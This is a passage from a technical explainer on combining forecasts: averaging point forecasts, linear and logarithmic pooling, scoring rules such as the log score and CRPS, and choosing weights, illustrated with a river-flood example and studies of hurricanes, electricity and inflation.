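(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − y)² = (x̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(x̄ − y) · (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄).

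The last term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging,

(x̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the averaged point equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. If the river peaks at 7 m, the members' squared errors are 0 and 9, which average 4.5. Their disagreement is 2.25, so the averaged point's squared error is 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, which matches its error of 1.5 m squared.

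Krogh and Vedelsby introduced the identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) and called the disagreement "ambiguity". Ambiguity doesn't depend on the outcome, so they could measure it on inputs whose right answers were unknown. They combined it with cross-validation, which tests each network on data held back from its training, to estimate the error of the whole ensemble.

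The identity holds for every outcome, even if the members are biased or dependent, so the averaged point is never worse than the average member. It can be worse than the best member, as it was when the river peaked at 7 m and the low model was exactly right. The averaged point beats both river models only if the peak is between 7.75 and 9.25 m, which has a 21% chance under the pool.

More disagreement is not always better, because it often comes with larger member errors. If the high model had predicted 13 m and the river had peaked at 7 m, the disagreement would have risen from 2.25 to 9. But the members' average squared error would have risen from 4.5 to 18, so the averaged point's squared error would have risen from 2.25 to 9. Ideally, the members' forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the outcome and their errors would cancel. Wang and colleagues point out that this is rare, since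 members usually share much of their data and use similar methods.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) takes the expected value of the identity for exchangeable members. The expected squared error of the average is then the squared bias that the members share, plus the variance of a single member's forecast, minus the expected disagreement. If the members' forecasts are also independent, the expected disagreement is (1 − 1/n) times that variance, so the variance of the average is 1/n of a single member's. The bias stays the same however many members there are.

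We can also use the identity to calculate how much forecasts disagree from their published errors. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) reports day-ahead forecasts of French electricity consumption, made by putting three different weather forecasts into the same kind of model. In 2024 the three load forecasts had root-mean-square errors of 1,004, 1,000 and 1,072 MW, and their simple average had an error of 957 MW. By the identity, the three forecasts differed from their average by about 370 MW (root mean square).

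Disagreement has opposite effects on the two kinds of forecast. The disagreement of 2.25 that makes the averaged river forecast better than its typical member also widens the pool. This is why Wang and colleagues warn that seeking diverse members may help a point forecast and harm a density forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the two kinds of forecast are the same, because the average of the members' probabilities is a linear pool. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI models that forecast such questions, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to other scores.

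### Averaging the points and fitting a distribution to past errors

A forecaster who averages point forecasts can still estimate uncertainty by fitting a distribution to the average's past errors and centering it on today's average.

The US National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* describes a well-known forecast of roughly this kind. The cone surrounds a single predicted track with circles, each sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 nautical miles five days ahead. The track is not a mechanical average, but according to the weather site Weather Underground, the center's forecasters lean heavily toward the consensus of several models.

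This method needs only point forecasts from the members and a record of past errors. If the n past errors are normal and independent, the standard error of their estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2n) of its value, which is 16% for n = 20 and 5% for n = 200. Estimating extreme quantiles takes more data, since 200 errors include only about two beyond the 99% quantile. The record also has to be relevant to today's forecast. De Vilmarest and colleagues estimated their combination weights from 2021 and 2022 only, because the weather forecasts had changed since their data began.

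If the members issue densities, the linear pool doesn't need a record of past errors, but it then depends on those densities being right. The pool can also use past errors, as Raftery and colleagues did when they estimated the width of the bell curves around their weather model runs. The main difference between the methods is that the pool puts a distribution around each member's forecast, whereas the point-forecast method puts one distribution around the average forecast.

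Averaging the point forecasts and fitting a distribution to the average's past errors can work much better than pooling when the members' errors cancel. Suppose that each river model's forecast is the true peak plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that the town has no other information about the peak. Each model's bell curve is then correct on its own, but the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. When the models predict 7 and 10 m, the correct density is N(8.5, 0.5), and the chance of a flood is 1.7%. The pool would put it at 25%. The fitted distribution would have a variance of about 0.5, so it would put the chance at about 1.7%.

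The same two forecasts can justify a flood probability of 25% or 1.7%, depending on why the models disagree. The pool is correct if one model is right and nobody knows which, while the averaged point forecast with fitted errors is correct if both models are noisy measurements of the same level. Past days when the forecasts were far apart can help to distinguish these cases, because the outcomes would usually have been near one of the two forecasts in the first case and near their midpoint in the second.

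Studies of electricity prices have found mixed results on whether to average point forecasts before using them to predict a distribution. *Averaging Predictive Distributions Across Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2019) starts with six point forecasts, made by fitting one model to different lengths of price history, from 56 to 728 days. It compares using all six as separate predictors of each percentile of the next day's price with using only their average. Using the average was more accurate in the Nordic and US markets for every length of record of past forecast errors from 14 to 364 days, although the gap narrowed with longer records. Records shorter than 14 days gave poor forecasts.

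The study suggests that the separate forecasts did worse because they required estimating seven parameters per percentile instead of two. Its most accurate forecasts came from averaging the point forecasts, fitting distributions with error records of several lengths, and then averaging those distributions in a linear pool.

Marcjasz, Uniejewski and Weron (2020), in *Probabilistic electricity price forecasting with NARX networks*, found that building the distributions directly from the point predictions was more accurate for their neural networks. They recommend considering combined point forecasts mainly when speed is critical.

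### When the average hides two scenarios

The most serious weakness of fitted errors is that they mix days when the members agreed with days when they didn't. Suppose the two river models agree on 90% of days, with an error variance of 1. On the other 10% they differ by 3 m and one of them, at random, is right. The average's error variance is 3.25 on those days and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.25 = 1.225 overall. A normal distribution with that variance is slightly too wide on most days. On a day with forecasts of 7 and 10 m, it gives a 9% chance of a flood instead of 25%, so the town doesn't put up the barrier.

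One remedy is to let the fitted variance depend on the members' disagreement. The pool adds one unit of variance for each unit of disagreement, whereas a regression can estimate from past data how much to add, which may be nothing. Krüger and Nolte (2015), in *Disagreement versus Uncertainty*, found that disagreement among survey forecasters can help predict the distribution of US economic variables, but that the model must have few parameters to avoid overfitting.

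De Vilmarest and colleagues had similar success with French electricity consumption. They averaged the three point forecasts and fitted a distribution to the average's errors, deliberately not combining the three density forecasts. They compared the results with a model that used only the Météo-France weather forecast, using quantile loss, which scores the forecast of a single quantile. The fitted distribution reduced the loss by 18% at the 1% quantile and 11% at the 99% quantile. When they added the standard deviation of the three load forecasts as a predictor of the variance, the reductions grew to 21% and 17%. This is good evidence that disagreement among the forecasts contained useful information about the tails, though it doesn't show how a linear pool would have performed.

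Even with the right variance, a normal distribution around the average has only one peak. N(8.5, 3.25) gives a 22% chance that the river will crest within half a meter of 8.5 m, compared with 14% under the pool. A forecaster could recover the two peaks by fitting the errors only on days when the models were about 3 m apart, but a year would have only about 36 such days.

Hurricane forecasters face this problem when a storm could take very different paths. As Hurricane Joaquin approached the Bahamas in 2015, five-day forecasts of its position ranged from landfall in the United States to east of Bermuda, according to *Track Uncertainty in High-Resolution HWRF Ensemble Forecasts of Hurricane Joaquin* (2019). When the runs cluster around two such paths, the average track passes between them, where few runs put the storm. The 2026 forecast cone would not show the split either, because its circles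 are the same size for every Atlantic storm. According to slides from the National Hurricane Conference (2017), a consensus of models is typically the best guidance on a storm's track, but it works poorly when the models predict very different scenarios.

Prince, Moskaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of Tropical Cyclone Track Bifurcation in the Coamps-TC and GFS Ensembles*, look for past forecasts in which the tracks of a 21-member ensemble split into separate branches, to find difficult cases that could guide improvements to the model.

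### Averaged weather maps

A further objection to averaging whole maps is that the result may be physically impossible. If one run puts 20 mm of rain on one town and a second run puts it on the next town, the average map has 10 mm on both, which neither run predicted. *OceanFlow* (2026) makes the same point about ocean currents and waves. When the members contain the same features in slightly different places, averaging smooths them away, so the average should not be interpreted as a possible state of the ocean.

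Tapiador and Verdejo, in *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting*, show how averaging point forecasts can misrepresent a system. Their simple chaotic example follows each value x with 1 − 2x², which produces values between −1 and 1, usually near those two extremes. They started an ensemble from points within 10⁻⁸ of 0.3 and averaged its members at every step. The average stayed close to zero, with a variance of 0.006 compared with 0.5 for the system, and no starting point produces a path like it. In a nine-member seasonal climate forecast, averaging removed the heaviest rain over the Pacific and gave California too much rain.

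Tapiador and Verdejo conclude that forecasters should choose a single member. But a formula they quote implies that averaging gives a smaller expected error at long range, when the runs no longer resemble each other or the real weather. A single run then has an expected squared error of 2U, where U is the natural variance of the weather, while the average of m runs has an error of (1 + 1/m)U. With nine runs, the error of a randomly chosen run is 80% larger than that of the average. Tapiador and Verdejo's rule for choosing does better than chance. In five forecasts of 180 days each, their chosen member was consistently closer to the best run than to the worst, but that doesn't show that it had a smaller squared error than the average.

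A good ensemble average should become blurrier as the forecast becomes less certain. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses this to test an AI weather model. The individual runs should keep a realistic amount of fine detail throughout the forecast, while their average should blur as they diverge. The model met both criteria.

Forecasters still want a single map, because large ensembles are hard to interpret and communicate. *HRRRCast* (2025), which describes an AI model for regional weather, uses the probability-matched mean as a compromise for radar images of rain. This method keeps the average map's pattern but replaces its intensities with values from the individual runs, assigned in rank order so that the highest values go where the average is highest. This restores realistic extremes, but the map doesn't show how uncertain their location is.

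The linear pool avoids the objection if the forecaster pools whole maps, because every draw from the pool then comes from a single member's forecast. If the forecaster pools the densities separately at each place, a map drawn from them can mix members' forecasts. It could take one town's rain from the first run and the other town's from the second, and so have 20 mm on both towns or on neither, even though each run has rain on exactly one of them.

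## Reasons to average when no single member is right

The law of total probability justifies the linear pool only if exactly one member's description applies. Other reasons to pool don't depend on this assumption. They concern the pool's score, its closeness to the members' forecasts, and its consistency when a user merges several outcomes into one.

### Never worse than the average member

The logarithm is a concave function, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve lies below the curve. The logarithm of an average is therefore at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Applied to the members' densities at the outcome y, it gives

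ln(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(y)) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ ln fᵢ(y).

Reversing the signs turns both sides into log scores:

−ln f(y) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ(−ln fᵢ(y)).

The linear pool's log score is never worse than the weighted average of its members' log scores, whatever the outcome and however wrong the members are.

If the river peaks at 7 m, the two river models, N(7, 1) and N(10, 1), have log scores of 0.92 and 5.42. A town that chose one of them by tossing a coin would therefore have an expected score of 3.17. The equally weighted pool has a density of (0.399 + 0.004)/2 = 0.202 at 7 m, so its log score is 1.60. *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools* (Krüger, 2012) describes pooling as a hedge against picking the wrong model.

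There is also a limit to how far the simple average can fall behind the best member. Let f_b(y) be the highest of the members' densities at the outcome. The average contains f_b(y)/n plus other terms that can't be negative, so f(y) ≥ f_b(y)/n and

−ln f(y) ≤ −ln f_b(y) + ln n.

With two members the gap is at most ln 2 = 0.69, and in the example it is 0.68. With ten members the gap is at most ln 10 = 2.30. If the weights are unequal, the bound is −ln w_b instead of ln n, so the pool may do much worse than a member with a very small weight.

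This limit applies to each forecast separately. If the low model were exactly right every day and the high model always 3 m too high, the simple average's log score would trail the low model's by 0.68 every day. Bayesian model averaging with equal prior probabilities has a stronger guarantee, that its *total* log score over the whole record trails the best member's by at most ln n. This holds because the product of its successive densities is the average of the members' products.

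The pool can't beat the best member's log score on a single occasion, because an average of densities can't exceed the largest of them, but it can beat every member's average score over several occasions. If each model issues the same forecast on two days and the river peaks at 7 m on one and 10 m on the other, each model's log score averages 3.17, while the pool's is 1.60 on both days.

### A constant gain under the CRPS

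Under the log score, the pool's gain over the average member depends on the outcome. The gain is 1.57 at 7 m but zero at 8.5 m, where the two densities are equal. Far into the tails, it can be arbitrarily large.

Under the CRPS the gain is the same for every outcome. At each threshold z, the pool's probability F(z) is the weighted average of the members' probabilities, so the identity for the squared error of an averaged point applies to the squared gap at that threshold. Adding up over all thresholds gives

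CRPS(F, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, y) − ∫ Σᵢ wᵢ(Fᵢ(z) − F(z))² dz.

The last term measures how much the members' whole distributions disagree, rather than their means. It doesn't contain y, so the forecaster knows the gain in advance. For the river models, the gain is 0.472 m.

| Forecast | Log score, peak at 7 m | Log score, peak at 8.5 m | CRPS, peak at 7 m | CRPS, peak at 8.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
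| Low model | 0.92 | 2.04 | 0.234 | 0.994 |
| High model | 5.42 | 2.04 | 2.437 | 0.994 |
| Average of the two scores | 3.17 | 2.04 | 1.335 | 0.994 |
| Linear pool | 1.60 | 2.04 | 0.863 | 0.522 |

With a peak at 8.5 m, the pool's CRPS is better than both members' scores, which can't happen with the log score.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same identity for a whole family of scores. A kernel score starts from a function L(x, y) that measures how far apart two outcomes are, and has the form

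S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X′),

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F. (L has to meet a technical condition that makes the score proper.) If L is the absolute difference, S is the CRPS. If L is the squared difference, S is the squared error of the forecast's mean. Other choices give the Brier score, a squared-error score for the probabilities of categories, and the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. The log score is not a kernel score.

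For every kernel score,

S(F, y) = Σᵢ wᵢS(Fᵢ, y) − D,

where D is the disagreement. The first term in the definition of S is an expected value under F, so pooling simply averages it. The gain comes from the second term, because two draws from the pool are on average at least as far apart as two draws from the same member. Krüger also shows that D = Σ wᵢwⱼd(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all pairs of members. Here d is the divergence between two forecasts, the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting one when the other is correct. For the CRPS, d is the integrated squared gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 1.889 for the river models, and a quarter of that is 0.472.

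Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, had already proved that the pool scores at least as well as its members do on average under any kernel score. They left open how the size of the gain depends on the score, and the formula for D gives that dependence for this family.

### The forecast closest to its members

A committee may want a forecast that represents its members' views, whether or not any of them is right. A natural choice is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from the members' forecasts. Krüger proves that this distribution is the linear pool when the divergence comes from any kernel score. The proof assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, however large.

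The reason is easy to see for the CRPS. The average divergence of a candidate distribution H from the members is

Σᵢ wᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(z) − H(z))² dz.

At each threshold z, the weighted mean of the members' probabilities has the smallest average squared distance from them. Using this mean at every threshold gives the linear pool, H(z) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(z). In the river example, the pool's average divergence from the two models is 0.47, compared with 0.58 for the single bell curve N(8.5, 1).

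With the log score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the best h depends on its direction. In one direction, it is ∫ fᵢ(y) ln[fᵢ(y)/h(y)] dy, the expected loss from reporting h when member i is correct. When we average this over the members, the only part that depends on h is −∫ f(y) ln h(y) dy, where f is the linear pool. This is the expected log score of h when outcomes follow f. Since the log score is proper, the linear pool again minimizes it.

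The other version, ∫ h(y) ln[h(y)/fᵢ(y)] dy, is the expected loss from reporting member i's density when h is correct. As Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, explain, the minimum is then the logarithmic pool, a weighted geometric mean of the densities:

f_log(y) = c · f₁(y)^w₁ · f₂(y)^w₂ · … · fₙ(y)^wₙ.

The constant c makes the total area equal to 1. For the river models, the logarithmic pool with equal weights is N(8.5, 1), which gives a 7% chance of a flood, compared with 25% under the linear pool. Whether the town puts up its barrier therefore depends on the choice of direction.

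Krüger considers this sensitivity a drawback of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and prefers kernel scores, whose divergences are symmetric. That preference is reasonable, but Koliander and colleagues show that other divergences lead to many other averages, including the harmonic mean. The argument from closeness is therefore only as strong as the case for a particular divergence. A forecast can also be close to the members but far from the outcome. If all the river models are 3 m too low, the forecast closest to them is also about 3 m too low.

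*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects the choice of pool to the score the forecaster cares about. In its example, three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool gives 35% and the logarithmic pool 31%.

Under squared error, the linear pool's forecast of 35% beats the models' average score by 0.065 whether or not the hurricane hits. A forecast of 40% would beat it by 0.128 if the hurricane hits but by only 0.028 if it doesn't. The linear pool thus has the largest guaranteed gain over a model chosen at random. Under the log score, the logarithmic pool has the largest guaranteed gain. It gains 0.17 either way, while the linear pool gains 0.30 if the hurricane hits and only 0.10 if it misses.

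Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool has no ln n limit on how far its log score can trail the best member's. If the high river model had predicted 20 m and the river had peaked at 7 m, the logarithmic pool would have been N(13.5, 1), with a log score of 22.0, compared with 1.6 for the linear pool. One member that gives the outcome almost no probability can make the logarithmic pool score very badly, whereas the linear pool does tolerably well as long as one member with a reasonable weight gives the outcome a reasonable density. The logarithmic pool's guarantee is also narrower, since Krüger showed in 2012 that it doesn't extend to the CRPS.

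### Merging outcomes before or after pooling

Users often need less detail than a forecast contains. Someone given separate probabilities for heavy rain, light rain and no rain may only want to know whether it will rain. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, gives an example with two forecasters, Rodrigo and Stefan.

| Forecast | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigo | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
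| Stefan | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Linear pool | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.515 |

Both forecasters give a 50% chance of no rain, but the logarithmic pool gives 51.5%. The logarithmic pool would have given 50% if they had merged heavy and light rain into "rain" before pooling. The linear pool gives 50% whether they merge the categories before or after pooling.

Statisticians call this kind of merging marginalization. For a joint forecast of temperature and wind, it means summing over all wind speeds to get the forecast for temperature alone. McConway proved in 1981 that, if there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools always give the same result whether the forecasts are pooled before or after marginalization. Dietrich and List present this theorem together with the unanimity condition, which requires that if all members issue the same forecast,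 the pool must be that forecast.

The argument takes four steps for outcomes A, B and C.

1. Merging B and C must leave the pooled probability of A unchanged. That probability can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities of A, and not on how they divide the rest between B and C.
2. By unanimity, an event to which every member gives zero probability has a pooled probability of zero. If everyone gives B zero probability, then A and "A or B" must have the same pooled probability. The same formula therefore applies to A and to "A or B". Repeating this with other events gives one formula, G, for all of them.
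3. Let x be the list of the members' probabilities of A and z the list for B. The pooled probabilities have to add up, so G(x + z) = G(x) + G(z). The only formulas that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with non-negative weights.
4. Unanimity then requires the weights to sum to 1.

Koliander and colleagues prove the corresponding result for densities. They also show that, if unanimity is not required, the pool may include an extra fixed density. For example, a town could give 10% of the weight to the long-run distribution of river levels, whatever the models predict.

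The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the forecaster also requires that relabeling the members leave the combined forecast unchanged, each of the n members gets weight 1/n.

Dietrich and List give a practical reason for wanting this consistency. Without it, whoever draws up the list of outcomes can influence the result, as splitting "rain" in two did above. The drawback is that each member must have the same weight for every event, so a committee can't give its wind expert more weight on wind and its rain expert more weight on rain.

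*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that pooling can discard useful evidence. In its example, someone asks two unfamiliar professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers to the second question could show that one professor isn't worth listening to on the first. Pooling only the answers about residence, with fixed weights, loses that information. This is a good objection to fixing the weights before seeing the forecasts, but it is weaker when the extra detail doesn't help in judging the members' reliability.

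### Updating before or after pooling

A different requirement is that the pooled forecast should be the same whether new information arrives before or after pooling. The linear pool does not meet it. Suppose that Rodrigo and Stefan both learn that heavy rain is impossible. By Bayes' rule, Rodrigo's probability of light rain becomes (1/3)/(5/6) = 40% and Stefan's becomes (1/6)/(2/3) = 25%, which average to 32.5%. If they pool first and then update, the probability is 0.25/0.75 = 33.3%.

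The logarithmic pool gives 32.0% in both orders. Updating multiplies each member's density by the same likelihood L(y), the probability of the new data if the outcome is y. In the logarithmic pool, these factors combine into L(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = L(y), because the weights sum to 1. Updating the pool directly multiplies it by the same factor.

Dietrich and List point out that if the order matters, someone who controls when information comes out can influence the combined forecast. A similar argument supports consistency when outcomes are merged, so ideally a pool would have both properties. But Koliander and colleagues show that any such pool must give all the weight to one fixed member.

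Elkin and Pettigrew don't think the linear pool's failure here is serious, because new evidence should change the weights. Rodrigo gave a probability of 5/6 to what the forecasters later learned, while Stefan gave it 2/3. Multiplying their equal weights by these probabilities and rescaling gives weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The average of the updated forecasts is then 5/9 × 40% + 4/9 × 25% = 33.3%, the same as pooling first and then updating. Bayesian model averaging changes weights in the same way. The two orders then agree, but only if the forecaster gives up equal weights as data arrive.

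A more general reply to both requirements is that a pooled distribution is not one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that Lindley, Genest and Zidek doubted whether such tests are appropriate.

Dietrich and List argue that the linear pool is a fair way to represent opinions but not a good way to combine the evidence behind them. When members have the same information, they favor the logarithmic pool. When each has private information, they favor multiplying the densities and correcting for any information the members share. Multiplying the two river densities gives N(8.5, 0.5), which was the correct forecast when the models' errors were independent and the town knew nothing else about the peak. If a forecaster knows how the members' information overlaps, this is a strong argument against the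 linear pool. Often nobody knows the overlap, and multiplying densities that rest on the same data would make the forecast far too narrow.

### Average members and best members

None of these arguments shows that the pool will beat its best member; that depends on the data. The score guarantees compare the pool only with its average member, which may be poor, and adding bad models makes that average easier to beat.

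Krüger's tests from 2012 are encouraging. They cover monthly forecasts of US consumer prices, industrial production, unemployment and the Treasury bill rate, for outcomes from January 1985 to November 2011. For each series, Krüger fitted eight autoregressive models, which predict a variable from its own recent values and sometimes those of a second variable. The models differed in the second variable and in whether they used seven or fourteen years of data. Forecasting the four series one, three and six months ahead, with three scores for each, gave 36 comparisons.

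The simple average beat all eight models in half of the comparisons and never ranked below fifth out of nine. Individual models were much less reliable, and one inflation model repeatedly moved between first and last place from month to month while the average stayed near the upper middle. Under the log score, no model significantly beat the average in any of 96 tests. The average did less well under the other scores, and some models significantly beat it for Treasury bills under a quadratic score.

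These results are good evidence that the simple average is a safe choice for this kind of model. But the 36 comparisons all draw on the same four series and eight closely related models, so the 18 successes are much weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be.

Krüger also simulated cases in which one of five models was exactly true. For series based on industrial production and unemployment, a standard statistical test detected that the true model was better than the simple average in only 9% of small samples and 14% of large ones, so averaging made the forecasts only slightly worse. For series based on the Treasury bill rate, where the five models differed much more, the test detected the true model's advantage in 69% of small samples and 94% of large ones.

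The later case studies in Krüger's 2026 paper are less favorable to equal weights. One combines the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a statistical model to predict two measures of US inflation jointly. For the current quarter, the survey had an average energy score of 1.10, the model 1.47 and their simple average 1.19. One year ahead, the scores were 1.83, 1.67 and 1.70. The average came second both times, but the better member changed, so a forecaster would have needed to know which one to use to beat the average.

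The survey's advantage was clearest in the fourth quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2020, when its forecasters knew about the current crisis and the model's data didn't yet reflect it. In those quarters, disagreement made up about half of the score implied by the pool's own distribution, compared with 7% in a typical quarter. Pooling's guaranteed gain over the average member was therefore unusually large when the survey's lower inflation forecasts were closer to what happened.

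## Equal weights and members of unequal accuracy

If one river model had a better record than the other, the town might want to give it more than half the weight. How much more depends on the difference in accuracy and on how much the two forecasts usually disagree.

### When equal weights are optimal

Under a kernel score such as the CRPS, the pool's score is the weighted average of its members' scores minus their disagreement. The expected score for fixed weights is therefore

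Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼdᵢⱼ,

where sᵢ is member i's expected score and dᵢⱼ is the expected divergence between members i and j. The second sum counts every pair of members once. Krüger proves that equal weights minimize this expression if two conditions hold:

- all members have the same expected score, s;
- all pairs of members have the same expected divergence, d.

Under the first condition, the first sum is s whatever the weights. Under the second, the other sum is d times the sum of the products wᵢwⱼ, which equals (1 − Σ wᵢ²)/2 because the weights sum to 1. The pool's expected score is then

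s − d(1 − Σ wᵢ²)/2.

This is lowest when every weight is 1/n, because equal weights minimize Σ wᵢ². The gain over a single member is then d(1 − 1/n)/2, so two members provide half of the gain that an unlimited number would, and ten provide 90%.

Exchangeable members meet both conditions. Swapping their labels doesn't change the joint distribution of forecasts and outcome, so every member has the same expected score and every pair is the same distance apart on average. Neural networks that differ only in their random seed are plausibly exchangeable, but a panel that mixes a survey, a statistical model and a machine-learning model may not be.

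The conditions are weaker than exchangeability, and they depend on the score. Squared error depends only on the members' means, so the variances of their forecast densities may differ. If the means are also unbiased, the conditions amount to equal error variances and the same correlation between every pair of errors. Krüger considers equal accuracy a reasonable default when the record is short, when forecasters come and go, or when their ranking keeps changing.

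With only two members, the second condition holds automatically, and we can work out the best weight when the first one fails. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

w₁ = 1/2 + (s₂ − s₁)/(2d),

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. The two river models, N(7, 1) and N(10, 1), have a divergence of 1.889 m. If the low model's expected CRPS were better by 0.2 m, its best weight would be 55%. Using 50% instead would raise the pool's expected CRPS by (s₂ − s₁)²/(4d), which is only 0.005 m. But if the models were much more alike, with a divergence of 0.2 m, the same difference in accuracy would justify giving the low model all of the weight.

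### Copies of one model

Suppose the town collects four forecasts, of which three are near-copies of the low model and one is the high model. Equal weights give the low model three quarters of the total, and the chance of a flood falls from 25% to 13%. With five near-copies it would fall to 8%. The near-copies add no new information about the river, yet five of them bring the chance below the 10% at which the barrier is worth putting up.

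This can happen even if all four forecasts are equally accurate, because the copies barely diverge from one another, so the second condition fails. With equal weights, the pool's expected gain over its average member is 3/4 × 1/4 × d, or about 0.19d. This is a quarter less than the 0.25d expected with the best weights, which give each distinct model half the total: 1/2 for the high model and 1/6 for each copy.

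Allen and colleagues studied wind forecasts from three models that the Swiss weather service uses. The finest-resolution model supplies 11 runs, the next 21 and the coarsest 51, so weighting all 83 runs equally would give the coarsest model 61% of the weight. When they estimated weights from past forecasts, the coarsest model got the least weight and the finest the most.

Krüger's formula also shows when a new member is worth adding. If it joins n equally weighted members and gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), the pool improves when

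s_new − s_pool < d × n/(n + 1),

where d is now the expected divergence between the new member and the existing pool. A member that is less accurate than the pool can therefore improve it by being different enough.

### One wildly wrong member

Suppose four models all forecast N(8, 1) for the river's peak in meters, and someone enters a fifth model's mean in centimeters, so that its forecast becomes N(800, 1). The simple average keeps 4/5 of the density on which the other four agree, whatever the outcome. Its log score is therefore at most

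ln(5/4) = 0.22

worse than theirs. (If the other four disagree, the same limit applies relative to their own simple average.)

The typing error, however, moves the pool's mean from 8 m to 166 m, and a larger error would move it further. The pool's median rises only to 8.3 m.

The forecast is unsafe to use despite the limit on the log score. The chance of passing 10 m rises from 2% to 22%, so the town would put up its barrier because of a typing error. The CRPS has no such limit. Between the four good forecasts and the bad one, the pool's cumulative distribution is 0.8 when it should be 1, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 m to the CRPS for every meter of the gap, or about 32 m here.

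A member that is always somewhat wrong is harder to spot than a unit error, which a forecaster can catch by checking the inputs. Such a member may worsen the log score by up to 0.22 on every occasion, which is a reason to let the weights depend on past performance.

### Weights for groups of members

The simplest departure from equal weights is to let groups differ and keep the weights equal within each group. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, write the pool as

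f(y) = Σₖ wₖ Σₗ gₖ(y | xₖₗ),

where xₖₗ is the forecast of run l in group k and gₖ is the density that the method places around it. If group k has Mₖ runs, the weights must satisfy Σ Mₖwₖ = 1.

In the 11-member Hungarian ensemble, if the control run has weight w and the ten perturbed runs share the rest equally, each perturbed run gets (1 − w)/10, so only one weight has to be estimated instead of ten. Ten cities and a 30-day training period give 300 forecasts from which to estimate that weight, the bias corrections and the width of the curves.

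Baran and colleagues also tried three groups. The weather service makes the perturbed runs in pairs, adding a disturbance to the starting conditions for one run and subtracting it for the other. With three groups, the five "plus" runs can have a different weight from the five "minus" runs.

Grouping would also solve the problem of the three near-copies, since the town could give the group half the weight. But somebody has to decide which models belong together, and real models often share only some of their data and code.

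### Weights from past performance

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights from the members' past performance. *Weights and Pools for a Norwegian Density Combination* (Bjørnland, Gerdrup and colleagues, 2010) uses weights of this kind for forecasts at Norway's central bank. Such weights tend to concentrate on one model, even if its lead is small. Starting from equal odds, an average advantage of 0.05 in log score per quarter makes the odds about 7 to 1 after ten years and 22,000 to 1 after fifty. Bjørnland and colleagues also point out that a model permanently loses all its weight if it gives a density of zero to a single outcome. They also tried weights based on the CRPS, which penalizes such misses less severely.

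The alternative is to choose the weights that would have given the *pool* the best past score. Hall and Mitchell proposed this in 2007, using the log score. Geweke and Amisano established theoretical properties of such pools in 2011, according to Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*. The weights minimize

−(1/T) Σₜ ln(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ(yₜ)),

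where fᵢₜ is member i's density on occasion t and yₜ is the outcome.

Optimized weights can stay spread across the members however long the record gets. Suppose the two river models issue the same forecasts every day, and the river follows the low model's density on a random 60% of days and the high model's on the other 40%. The low model's log score is better by 0.9 per day on average, so after ten days the Bayesian odds in its favor are typically about 8,000 to 1. The Bayesian forecast then gives a 0.1% chance of a flood, when the correct figure is 20%. The optimized weights approach 60% and 40%, because the pool with those weights is the correct density and the log score is proper. That pool's expected log score is below 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the low model alone.

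For kernel scores, the forecaster replaces the expected scores and divergences in Krüger's formula with their past averages and minimizes the result. Allen and colleagues prove that this minimization is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves quickly even when the outcome has many dimensions.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Optimized weights often do worse in practice than equal weights, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. With enough data from a stable process, they couldn't do worse, because equal weights are among the options. Most of the evidence for the puzzle comes from point forecasts. Wang and colleagues report in their review that a simple average ranked third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, and that a 2013 comparison of methods for forecasting GDP growth and unemployment found few that beat equal weights.

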